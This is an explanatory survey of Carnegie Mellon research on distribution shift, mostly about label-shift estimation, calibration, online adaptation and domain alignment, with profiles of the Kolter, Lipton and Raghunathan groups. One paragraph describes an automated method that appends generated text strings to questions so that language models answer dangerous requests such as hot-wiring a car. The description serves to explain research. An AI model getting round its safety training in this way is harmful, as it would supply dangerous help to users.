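# Carnegie Mellon research on distribution shift and the fragility of fine-tuned models

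## What is distribution shift, and who at Carnegie Mellon studies it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Developers usually test a model on examples held out from the same collection as its training data, so the test cannot reveal a shift. Many deployed systems are then used on different kinds of data, and their accuracy can drop substantially.

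One well-measured example of distribution shift is a tumor detector used at a new hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes image classifiers trained to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread there. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the same data and reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 test patches from those same slides, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at a hospital not used in training. Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on the new one. Half the patches contain tumor, so random guessing would score 50%, and the detector lost more than half of its advantage over chance at the new hospital.

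The drop is probably due to differences in how laboratories stain tissue before they put it under a microscope. Earlier work on similar datasets suggests these differences account for most of the variation between hospitals. The size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy varied by five or six points (one standard deviation) between training runs, and the new hospital's slides may be harder to read. Where they could, Koh and colleagues checked whether the test data was harder by training a second model on a mixture that included data from the test locations. For a detector of wheat heads in field photographs, this second model was 63.3% accurate on the test countries, against 49.6% for the model trained without images from them, so difficulty alone does not explain that gap. There is no such comparison for the tumor detector's 93.2%.

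Koh and colleagues also tested three existing training algorithms designed to resist shift. On the tumor data, these reached 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% at the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The spread of six to eight points between runs is too large to rank the four methods reliably, but none of the three algorithms beat ordinary training.

The shift at the new hospital is natural because nobody was trying to fool the detector. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is the study of inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. For example, in 2023 the team of Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, built a system that automatically generated strings of text to attach to questions. According to the university's account a year later, these strings caused language models to answer dangerous requests, such as how to hot-wire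 a car. Researchers measure robustness to natural shift by average accuracy on new inputs, and robustness to an adversary by the accuracy that remains after the worst alteration the adversary is allowed to make. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Kinds of shift

Each example pairs an input x (a tissue patch, a patient's symptoms) with a label y (tumor or no tumor, the disease). A distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. Training examples come from one distribution, and test examples come from the same one or another. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new examples from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on examples from a different one. Both terms are relative to a training set. The fourth hospital is out-of-distribution only because the training data didn't include its slides.

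There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, p(y) is how common each label is, p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given its label. Each named kind of shift is an assumption that one factor changes while the other factor in the same product, p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), stays fixed.

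Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The model receives a different mix of inputs, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak changes how many patients have a disease without changing the symptoms it causes.

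Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 20% of people without flu do. In a quiet month, one clinic patient in ten has flu, so 26% of patients cough (8% with flu and 18% without), and a coughing patient has flu with probability 8/26, or about 31%. During an outbreak, half the patients have flu, so 50% of patients cough, and a coughing patient has flu with probability 40/50, or 80%. The cough rates among people with and without flu haven't changed, but the best guess for a coughing patient has changed from no flu to flu. Label shift therefore changes both p(x) and p(y|x), and a diagnostic model trained on data from the quiet month will systematically underestimate the probability of flu during an outbreak.

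The covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions can hold at once. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook Zachary Lipton co-wrote, notes that if the input fully determines the label, p(y|x) cannot change, so covariate shift holds even where the label causes the input. According to the chapter, label-shift methods are often still preferable in such cases because they work with objects the size of the label set, which is small, while covariate-shift methods work with objects the size of the input, which is very large for an image. The chapter also describes concept shift, in which the definition of the label changes, so the same x should now get a different y.

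With real data, one has to work out which kind of shift has occurred. In the tumor data, both test sets were built with equal numbers of tumor and normal patches, so p(y) is the same and there is no label shift. The look of the tissue within each class, p(x|y), does change. This is close to covariate shift if a pathologist would give a patch the same label whatever its stain, which seems a fair assumption. In a real hospital, the proportion of patches with tumor would probably differ too, and then neither the label shift nor the covariate shift assumption would hold exactly.

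### Inside a classifier

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The loss is at or near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. ID loss and OOD loss are the average losses over the two distributions. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples and uses no other data.

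In a neural network, the layers before the last one turn an input into features, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarize it. The last layer, called the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write this model as f(x) = vᵀg(x) in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, where g(x) is the list of features and v is the head. A developer who starts from a pretrained network can either keep g frozen and train only a new v, which is called linear probing, or change both, which is called fine-tuning.

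Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches actual outcomes. If a tumor detector is calibrated, about 80% of the patches to which it assigns an 80% chance of tumor contain one. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a detector that assigned a 50% chance to every patch would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but useless. Calibration can also fail under shift. If the detector's average confidence stayed at 93% in the new hospital while its accuracy dropped to 70%, a doctor who relied on its confidence would have no warning of the drop.

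### From base model to assistant

A modern language model is trained in several rounds, each of which changes the same weights. The first round, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large and broad body of text, and the loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

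In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of several answers is better. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or handle them properly. A customer may then fine-tune the assistant again on narrower data, such as a company's support tickets or a set of math problems. This is benign fine-tuning if the data are harmless and the customer does not intend to weaken the model's safety.

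"Out-of-distribution" is ambiguous for a fine-tuned language model. Pretraining probably included something like almost any ordinary request, but after fine-tuning on math problems, a request for medical advice lies outside the distribution of the most recent training. The theoretical analysis by Kumar and colleagues makes the same distinction for classifiers. It assumes that pretraining covered both ID and OOD inputs and that only the fine-tuning data are narrow, so any loss of performance on OOD inputs is a loss of something the model already had.

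Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfills. A lower ASR is safer. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose, whether they disguised them, and who or what judges whether an answer complies, so values from different studies are rarely comparable. A model could also reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

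### The groups at Carnegie Mellon

Much of the university's work on these problems comes from the groups of Kolter, Lipton and Aditi Raghunathan.

Kolter has been at Carnegie Mellon longest. According to his university profile, he earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2010 and held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT until 2012. He joined the School of Computer Science about a year later. On June 15, 2024, he became head of the Machine Learning Department, which the university founded in 2006 and describes as the first academic department of its kind. He built his early reputation on adversarial robustness. SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, credited him in a 2025 biography with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, though Raghunathan, then a student at Stanford, published certified defenses of her own in 2018. More recently, his group has studied how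 training data shape a model, and he has worked on safety pretraining, which filters, rewrites and labels the pretraining data so that a model learns safe behavior from the start. He also has industry ties relevant to his safety research. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and, according to his own biography, chairs its safety and security committee and co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company.

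Lipton directs the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence lab and holds the Raj Reddy associate professorship of machine learning. His interest in shift developed alongside medical applications. He is also chief technology officer and chief scientist of Abridge, a company whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. According to the lab's page on Lipton, a key theme of his work is using the causal structure behind the data while staying compatible with modern deep learning. The 2018 label-shift paper fits that description, since its method depends on the causal claim that diseases cause symptoms. His group has since worked on domain adaptation, which uses unlabeled data from the new distribution to adjust a model to it.

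Raghunathan was the last to join Carnegie Mellon, arriving in fall 2022 as an assistant professor of computer science with an affiliation in the Machine Learning Department. She had received her doctorate from Stanford in 2021 under Percy Liang and then done a postdoc at Berkeley. She was still at Carnegie Mellon in April 2026. Her group works on robust fine-tuning, forgetting, and estimating a model's accuracy in new conditions.

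One of the results this research builds on came from Stanford. The 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can leave a model less accurate on unfamiliar data than linear probing does, lists only Stanford's Department of Computer Science as an affiliation. Raghunathan, its second author, moved to Carnegie Mellon after the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. She also co-authored *Accuracy on the Line*, which is older.

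Raghunathan continued this research at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 she published a paper on better fine-tuning of image models with Kolter, Sachin Goyal and Ananya Kumar, the first author of the Stanford paper, according to ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications. Her group then turned to language models, publishing a study of catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new) in 2024 and one on how overly long pretraining harms later fine-tuning in 2025. By then the three groups often worked together. Raghunathan and Kolter published a paper on predicting accuracy under shift in 2022, Raghunathan and Lipton published one on learning from unlabeled data in 2023, and all three coauthored two papers in 2024 on selecting pretraining data for models of images and text.

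A common worry behind these projects is how much a good test score guarantees. At the new hospital, the model's weights stayed fixed while the data changed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model may then face familiar or unfamiliar inputs. *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?*, a 2025 profile of Raghunathan by her funder, Schmidt Sciences, describes a language model that became less likely to rely on new information it was given, even as its scores on standard benchmarks rose. In the abstract of her Princeton talk, *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale* (2026), she goes further and argues that attempts to add reliability after training fail because standard training entangles everything a model learns in the same neurons. A talk abstract is thin support for so general a claim, but her argument raises a question that applies to both tumor detectors and chat assistants,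 which is how much of what a model has learned survives when it meets new data or is trained further.

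## How can a classifier be corrected when only the mix of labels changes?

A clinic in a flu outbreak needs to know the new share of sick patients to correct a model trained in a quiet month. Under the label-shift assumption, it can estimate that share from unlabeled patient records, which avoids the slow and expensive work of diagnosing a fresh sample of patients by hand and retraining.

The assumption is most plausible when the label causes the input. For example, the number of people with flu depends on the season and on contagion, while the way flu produces a cough depends on the body. The same reasoning applies to image recognition, since objects cause the pictures of them. Researchers call this setting anticausal learning because the model predicts a cause from its effects.

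If p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, is fixed, the new inputs are a blend of known ingredients in unknown proportions. Write p for the source distribution, which supplied the labeled training data, and q for the target distribution, where the model is now in use. Then

q(x) = Σ_y p(x|y) q(y)

The labeled data show what each class looks like, and the unlabeled data show the classes mixed together. The only unknowns are the class proportions q(y), one number per class. In practice nobody can estimate p(x|y) well when x is a chest X-ray with many thousands of pixels, so a usable method needs a much smaller summary of x.

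### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton and colleagues used the classifier's own prediction, ŷ, as the summary. It depends on the true label only through the input, so if p(x|y) hasn't changed, neither has the rate at which the classifier gives each answer to members of each class. In symbols, q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). The share of target inputs that receive a given prediction is then

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) · q(y)/p(y)

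Let C be the matrix of joint probabilities p(ŷ, y), the classifier's confusion matrix on source data. Let μ be the list of shares q(ŷ), and let w(y) = q(y)/p(y) be the importance weight of each class, the factor by which it has become more or less common. The equation is then Cw = μ. The developer can estimate C from labeled source examples held out of training, and μ by running the classifier on unlabeled target data. The weights are w = C⁻¹μ, and multiplying each weight by p(y) gives the new class proportions q(y).

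Suppose 10% of patients in the source data are sick, and the classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Of all source patients, 8% are sick and flagged, 9% healthy and flagged, 2% sick and missed, and 81% healthy and cleared. At the new clinic the classifier flags 31% of patients. The two equations are

0.08 w(sick) + 0.09 w(healthy) = 0.31

0.02 w(sick) + 0.81 w(healthy) = 0.69

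and the solution is w(sick) = 3 and w(healthy) ≈ 0.78. The estimate is that 3 × 10% = 30% of the new patients are sick.

The share of patients the classifier flags is generally a poor estimate of the share who are sick, although the two happen to be close here. In the source data it flags 17% of patients when 10% are sick, and if half were sick it would flag only 45%.

The method needs two conditions besides label shift. Every class that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise no labeled data would show what its members look like. C must also be invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of predictions is a combination of the other classes' patterns. A classifier that flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate would fail this condition, because the share of patients flagged would be the same however many were sick. A developer can check invertibility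 before deployment, using only source data. The classifier can be biased, uncalibrated or fairly inaccurate and still qualify.

Under these conditions Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimator is consistent, so the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow. They also bounded the error. With n labeled source examples, m unlabeled target examples, k classes and a constant A, and provided n is large enough, it is very likely that

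‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where σ is the smallest singular value of C, a measure of how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. A weak classifier has a small σ and needs more data. In the clinic example, a sample of 1,000 new patients pins down the sick share to within about two percentage points (one standard error), if C is known exactly. Had the classifier flagged only 20% of sick patients instead of 80%, the standard error would be about eleven points.

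Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the share of the rarest class, so the estimate is fragile when the source dataset has few sick patients. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend training on equal numbers of each class when the developer can choose the mix and knows nothing about the target.

In 1966, epidemiologists used a correction for screening tests similar to this matrix equation, which the three researchers learned after submitting their paper. They contributed the guarantees and showed that the approach works with modern classifiers on high-dimensional inputs.

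### Testing for a shift and correcting the model

The same equation also gives a test for label shift. If C is invertible, q(y) = p(y) exactly when q(ŷ) = p(ŷ), so a developer can use any standard two-sample test to compare the classifier's predictions on held-out source data with its predictions on target data. Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by removing a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets. With half of the fives removed, their test detected the change more reliably than a leading test that compared the images directly, and training the classifier for longer improved it further. When there was no shift, the test's false alarm rate stayed at the chosen level. Predictions can also change for other reasons, so a positive result doesn't establish that only the mix of labels changed.

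Once the weights are known, there are two ways to correct the classifier. Lipton and colleagues retrained it, multiplying the loss on each source example by the weight of its class. In the clinic example, each sick patient in the training data would count three times and each healthy one 0.78 times. The estimated weights of rare classes can be negative, which would reward the model for mistakes, so the algorithm sets those weights to zero. The algorithm leaves the classifier uncorrected when σ is too small for the estimate to be reliable.

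The other way leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its output by Bayes' rule:

q(y|x) ∝ w(y) p(y|x)

If the model gave a patient a 25% chance of being sick, the adjusted scores are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for sick and 0.75 × 0.78 ≈ 0.58 for healthy. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a 56% chance of being sick, so the diagnosis changes from healthy to sick. This correction takes much less computation than retraining, but it relies on the original probabilities being calibrated. It may also work better for deep networks, since Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that weighting the training examples affects such networks less than the theory suggests.

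### Getting more from the same data

Inverting an estimated matrix is risky when the sample is small. If the true C is close to non-invertible, sampling noise can bring its estimate closer still, and the computed weights can be arbitrarily wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replaced the inversion with a penalized fit. They wrote the weights as w = 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no shift, and chose the θ that minimizes

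‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where b̂ is the difference between the prediction shares observed in the target and those expected without a shift. The first term asks for a good fit to the data. The second pulls the estimate toward no shift, with a strength Δ meant to reflect the uncertainty in Ĉ. The final weights are 1 + λθ, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and lets a developer apply only part of the correction.

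The best amount of correction depends on how much target data there is. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 1,000 source examples and five of the ten digits made rare. Accuracy was highest with no correction when they had very few target examples, with a partial correction when they had between 10 and 500, and with the full correction when they had more than 1,000. Their method beat plain inversion to varying degrees on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, most clearly under large shifts. They also warned that a classifier trained without weights sometimes beat both methods.

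An older method, proposed by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002, looks for the class proportions that make the unlabeled target data most likely, without using a confusion matrix. It starts from the source proportions, uses them to compute each new patient's chance of being sick, averages those chances to get new proportions, and repeats. In the clinic example, if we know only whether the classifier flagged each patient, the estimate goes from 10% to 16%, 22% and 25%, and settles at 30%, the same answer that matrix inversion gives. The procedure has more information to use when it has a full probability for each patient.

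This iterative method treats the classifier's probabilities as accurate, but modern neural networks are often overconfident. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, added a calibration step. On held-out source data, they fitted one number that softens all the model's scores and an adjustment for each class that removes systematic over- or underprediction. They also proved that the likelihood is concave in the class proportions, so the iteration cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

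Their experiments created shift by resampling test images according to randomly drawn class proportions. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated weights for several methods. The CIFAR-10 results use 8,000 validation and 8,000 test images, and the results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, use 10,000 of each.

| Method | CIFAR-10, strong shift | CIFAR-100, strong shift | CIFAR-100, mild shift |
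|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inversion, predicted classes only | 0.00125 | 0.587 | 0.206 |
| Matrix inversion, calibrated probabilities | 0.00104 | 0.304 | 0.097 |
| Regularized, calibrated probabilities | 0.00093 | 0.236 | 0.073 |
| Maximum likelihood, uncalibrated | 0.00795 | 1.716 | 0.363 |
| Maximum likelihood, calibrated | 0.00022 | 0.116 | 0.088 |

Without calibration, maximum likelihood was the worst method in every comparison. With calibration, it was clearly the best under strong shift, though the regularized method was slightly better under mild shift on CIFAR-100. Adjusting the CIFAR-10 classifier's output with the calibrated estimates raised its accuracy by a median of 5.8 points under strong shift, 2.1 under moderate shift and 0.8 under mild shift. The ranking also held for photographs of retinas with and without diabetic eye disease. When the healthy share rose from 73% to 90%,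 the error with 1,500 examples was 0.010 for calibrated maximum likelihood and 0.014 for calibrated matrix inversion.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020), from Lipton's group and statisticians at Carnegie Mellon, made clear why calibration matters so much. The paper treats all these methods as one two-step procedure that summarizes each input, then finds the class weights that make the summaries of the source data match those of the target. Matrix inversion summarizes an input by its predicted class, while maximum likelihood uses all the predicted probabilities.

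Both approaches need an invertible confusion matrix. Maximum likelihood is guaranteed to be consistent if the model is also calibrated in a strict sense, meaning that among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Garg and colleagues gave an example where, without calibration, the estimate is wrong however much data there is, and the error grows with the size of the shift. Their general error bound has one term that shrinks as the target sample grows and another, proportional to the miscalibration, that more target data cannot remove.

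Matrix inversion doesn't need a calibrated model because tabulating predictions against true labels is itself a coarse form of calibration. A patient with a 51% chance of being sick and one with a 99% chance both count simply as flagged. To test whether this lost detail explains the gap, Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on the coarse summary alone. Its error was about the same as that of matrix inversion, so maximum likelihood's advantage comes almost entirely from the finer information rather than the choice of objective. With the finer information, its squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

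A developer with a well-calibrated model and enough held-out data should therefore probably use maximum likelihood, while one who can't trust the model's probabilities has reason to prefer the confusion matrix. These comparisons are weaker evidence of how much either method would help a real clinic, because the image experiments resampled existing datasets in a way that guaranteed the label-shift assumption would hold.

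### When the proportions keep drifting

All of these methods assume that the proportions change once and then stay fixed. But flu cases rise and fall through the year, and a model may have to diagnose each patient on arrival without waiting for a batch of new records. Lipton and colleagues had already noticed this difficulty in 2018. Using a longer stretch of recent data makes an estimate of the proportions less noisy but more out of date.

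In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) formalized this as online label shift. At each step the model receives one unlabeled input drawn with the current label proportions q_t, makes a prediction, and never receives the true label. They showed that a single prediction gives an unbiased estimate of q_t. In the clinic example, a flagged patient yields an estimate that 129% of patients are sick, and an unflagged patient yields an estimate of −14%. Neither is a possible proportion, but if the classifier flags 31% of patients, the estimates average exactly 30%.

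Wu and colleagues fed these estimates into standard online learning algorithms, which update the class weights a little after every input. They proved that if the loss is convex in those weights, the average regret over T steps, meaning the extra error compared with the best fixed set of weights, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. They checked that the loss was roughly convex in their experiments.

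A fixed set of weights is a weak benchmark when the proportions change a lot. Wu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images that alternated between mostly dogs and mostly cats every 10,000 steps. The unadapted model had an error of 11.6%, the best fixed weights 10.2%, and their online gradient method 10.1%. A simple average over the last 1,000 estimates cut the error to 7.8%. But when the mix alternated every 1,000 steps, the same average had an error of 11.2%, because the window always reflected the wrong phase. The right window depends on how fast the proportions change, which the developer usually doesn't know.

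Their other experiment used a real shift. They trained a model to sort computer-science preprints into 23 categories and tested it on later submissions, as the popularity of fields changed. The error fell from 27.2% without adaptation to 25.5% with the online gradient method, about the same as with the best fixed weights. This gain is much smaller than the largest gains in the simulations. That may be partly because each field's vocabulary also changes over the years, which correcting the label proportions cannot fix.

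A stricter standard is dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm at every step with a model that knows the current label proportions. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) achieved a strong bound on dynamic regret, but its algorithms needed a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out most neural networks and decision trees. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between UC Santa Barbara and Carnegie Mellon, removed that requirement by tracking the proportions separately from the classifier.

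Their algorithm turns each new input into a noisy estimate of q_t by inverting the confusion matrix, as before. It passes the estimates to an online regression method, a procedure for following a moving quantity through noisy measurements, which in effect averages over long stretches when the proportions are stable and short ones when they are moving. It then multiplies the original classifier's probabilities by the estimated weights. Let V be the total amount by which the proportions change over all T steps. Leaving out constants, logarithms, and factors for the number of classes and the quality of the classifier, the expected total dynamic regret is at most

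T^(2/3) V^(1/3) + √T

The algorithm achieves this without knowing V in advance. Its average regret per step goes to zero as long as the total drift grows more slowly than the number of steps. Baby and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can have a better worst case in T and V, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the confusion matrix is known exactly or almost exactly, which in practice requires a labeled dataset that is large relative to the length of deployment.

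The new algorithm modestly outperformed simpler methods in experiments. With ten new CIFAR-10 images at each of 1,000 steps, and label proportions that switched at random, the error was 16% with no adaptation, 11% for a running average of all past estimates, and 10% for the new algorithm. On preprint categories with the same kind of simulated shift, the errors were 23%, 20% and 19%. When the proportions moved in a smooth wave, the running average did as well as the new algorithm on both datasets. A classifier that used the true proportions had an error of 5.4% on CIFAR-10 under random switching, so about half of the new algorithm's error came from imperfect tracking of those proportions. The new algorithm's advantage was largest when labeled data for estimating the confusion matrix were scarce. It also works with models that gradient methods can't update, such as random forests.

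Reweighting does not change the original model's features. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) combines online methods, including that of Baby and colleagues, with updates to the feature layers during deployment. Its regret bound is tighter than theirs when the updates improve the features.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly refined the estimates or extended them to new kinds of label. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) extends the framework to the time until an event such as death, where a short list of class weights is not enough. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops statistical inference under label shift, building on a procedure designed to tolerate errors in some of the models it uses.

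In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report that their method consistently beat maximum likelihood for classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across several types of calibration and sizes of shift. Both are small benchmarks with ten classes, so it is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to harder data. A single estimate of the weights also doesn't show how far off it might be. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) addresses this by constructing confidence regions for the weights that are valid for finite samples, so a hospital with a few hundred new records could see the range of disease rates consistent with those records.

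## What can be done when more than the mix of labels changes?

Label-shift methods assume that sick patients at a new clinic have the same symptoms as sick patients in the training data. Suppose a new strain of flu causes different symptoms, and the classifier now flags only 60% of sick patients rather than 80%. It still flags 10% of healthy ones. If 30% of the clinic's patients are sick, the classifier flags 25% of all patients (18% sick and 7% healthy). Matrix inversion still uses the old rates, so it estimates that 21% are sick.

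Unlabeled data cannot reveal this error, because a clinic where symptoms hadn't changed and 21% of patients were sick would also have 25% of its patients flagged. Complete patient records don't necessarily help either. Suppose two in seven sick patients now have records just like those of healthy patients, while the other five look as sick patients did before. The classifier then flags 60% of the sick, and the clinic's records as a whole look exactly like those of the clinic where 21% are sick. The clinic could tell the difference only by diagnosing some of the new patients.

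In practice, other things often change along with the mix of labels. Garg, Erickson and colleagues point out in *RLSbench* (2023) that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that no method for adapting a model to a new domain with unlabeled data can guarantee accuracy there without further assumptions, so methods differ mainly in what they assume.

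### Aligning features

One popular approach tries to make the features of source and target data indistinguishable. The domain-adversarial network that Ganin and colleagues published in 2016 has an encoder that produces features, a label classifier trained on the labeled source data, and a domain classifier trained to distinguish source features from target features. Training adjusts the encoder to make the label classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. The hope is that if the two sets of features have the same distribution, a label classifier that is accurate on the source will also be accurate on the target.

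The usual justification is an upper bound on target error. Leaving out constants and sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + distance between the feature distributions + λ*

where λ* is the lowest total error that any one classifier can achieve on the two domains together. Adversarial training lowers the first two terms. However, λ* depends on the features, so training the encoder can raise it.

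In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) gave a simple example in which aligning the source and target inputs makes it impossible to classify both accurately. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. A classifier that labels inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 as positive is perfect on both. If an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1. The alignment is perfect, but source positives are in the upper half and target positives are in the lower half. Any label at any point is now wrong for one of the domains, so the two error rates always sum to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

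Label proportions are equal in that example, so the failure comes from an unlucky alignment, and a different one would have worked. When the proportions differ, every exact alignment causes errors. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a source with 50% cats and 50% dogs and a target with 75% cats and 25% dogs. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of animals as dogs in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore labels half the target animals as dogs when only a quarter are dogs, so at least a quarter of its target labels are wrong. In general, with exact alignment and zero source error, the target error is at least the difference between the source and target proportions.

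Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers imperfect alignment and imperfect source accuracy:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²

Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two distributions differ. The bound applies when the label distributions differ by at least as much as the feature distributions. They acknowledged that it is loose. For the cats and dogs, it guarantees a total error of at least about 2.4%, while simple counting gives 25%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for perfect alignment and calls such algorithms fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ.

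Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial training on three collections of digit images with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the digits also look different in each collection, so the label proportions may not be the only cause of the decline.

Wu and colleagues proposed a looser requirement. Write p(z) and q(z) for how common a feature value z is in the source and the target. Instead of p(z) = q(z), they asked only that

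q(z) ≤ (1 + β) p(z)

for every z. Target data must then fall where there is source data, but can be up to 1 + β times as concentrated there. With β = 0.5, all the target cats can join the source cats, since cats are 1.5 times as common in the target.

This allows a good alignment but doesn't ensure one, because the encoder could still place target cats among source dogs. To rule that out, Wu and colleagues assumed that a chain of similar examples with the same label connects the target data to the source data. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium and large ones. An encoder that gives similar inputs similar features can't split a connected group between two well-separated regions, so it has to place the large cats with the medium ones. Their bound on target error includes a term for the share of target data without such a chain.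 A developer can't measure that share without target labels.

They tested the method by transferring between two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The source had all ten digits, while the target had either all ten or only half of them. The table shows target accuracy in percent, with the range across six versions of the relaxed method.

| Transfer | Digits in target | Source-only training | Exact adversarial alignment | Relaxed alignment |
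|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6–81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 48.7–67.5 |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 72.3–82.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 68.2–86.6 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 34.7–45.4 |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 58.5–78.8 |

Exact alignment helped when the proportions matched, but did worse than no adaptation in three of the four cases where they didn't. The best relaxed version beat source-only training in every case, but the worst sometimes fell below it. A developer without target labels would have trouble knowing which version to use.

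### New classes and missing values

Another approach relaxes only one part of the label-shift assumption. Ordinary label shift requires that every class in the target also occur in the source, which fails when a new disease appears. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, allowed one new class while assuming that the old classes still look the same.

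The new class could look like anything, including a blend of the old ones, so its share can't always be determined. The researchers proved that determining it requires some region of inputs where the new class never occurs and where the old classes' patterns can be told apart. This condition is not sufficient, because two such regions can give different answers. The share can be determined if each old class has inputs that no other class produces. For example, if only flu patients have a certain test result, 40% of flu patients had it in the source data, and 12% of all new patients have it, then 30% of the new patients have flu. Repeating this for each old disease and subtracting the total from 100% gives the share of the new one.

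Estimating each old class's share of the target data separately lets errors add up in the new class's share, which is whatever remains. PULSE, the method of Garg and colleagues, uses the separate estimates only for the relative sizes of the old classes. It resamples the source data to match those relative sizes, then treats the target as a mixture of two parts, the resampled source and the new class. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 86.1%, against 83.6% for separate estimates and 70.4% for the best of five general methods for handling new classes. On a set of skin-disease images, its accuracy was 48.9%, against 46.0% for separate estimates. The researchers built the shifts so that the assumption would hold, and they ran the general methods with default settings that did not always suit those methods.

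Changes in record-keeping cause another kind of shift. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied source and target data that differ only in which values are missing. If the records mark missing values, the problem reduces to covariate shift.

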